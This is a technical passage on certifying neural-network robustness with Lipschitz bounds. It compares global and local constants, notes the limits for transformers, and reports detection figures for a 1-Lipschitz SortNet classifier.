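Building the constant in requires training a new network, so for a network that can't be retrained, a local bound or a direct verifier is the only way to get a deterministic guarantee. The same holds for most transformers, because ordinary attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. A built-in constant also applies to only one norm. A network that is 1-Lipschitz in the 2-norm may have a constant of up to 55 for ∞-norm changes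 to a CIFAR-10 image, and only a bound computed for the ∞-norm can show whether the true value is smaller.

Even a 1-Lipschitz network may be less steep near a particular input than its global constant allows. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) tests this on SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network, with a detector that rejects suspicious images. At a distance of 0.3, the detector wrongly rejected 31.5% of clean images with the global constant, and 21.3% and 25.8% with two versions of a local estimate. With the global constant, the detector provably caught every successful attack. With the two local versions, only 59% and 41% of successful attacks were both rejected and covered by the guarantee, because an estimate can fall below the true local constant.
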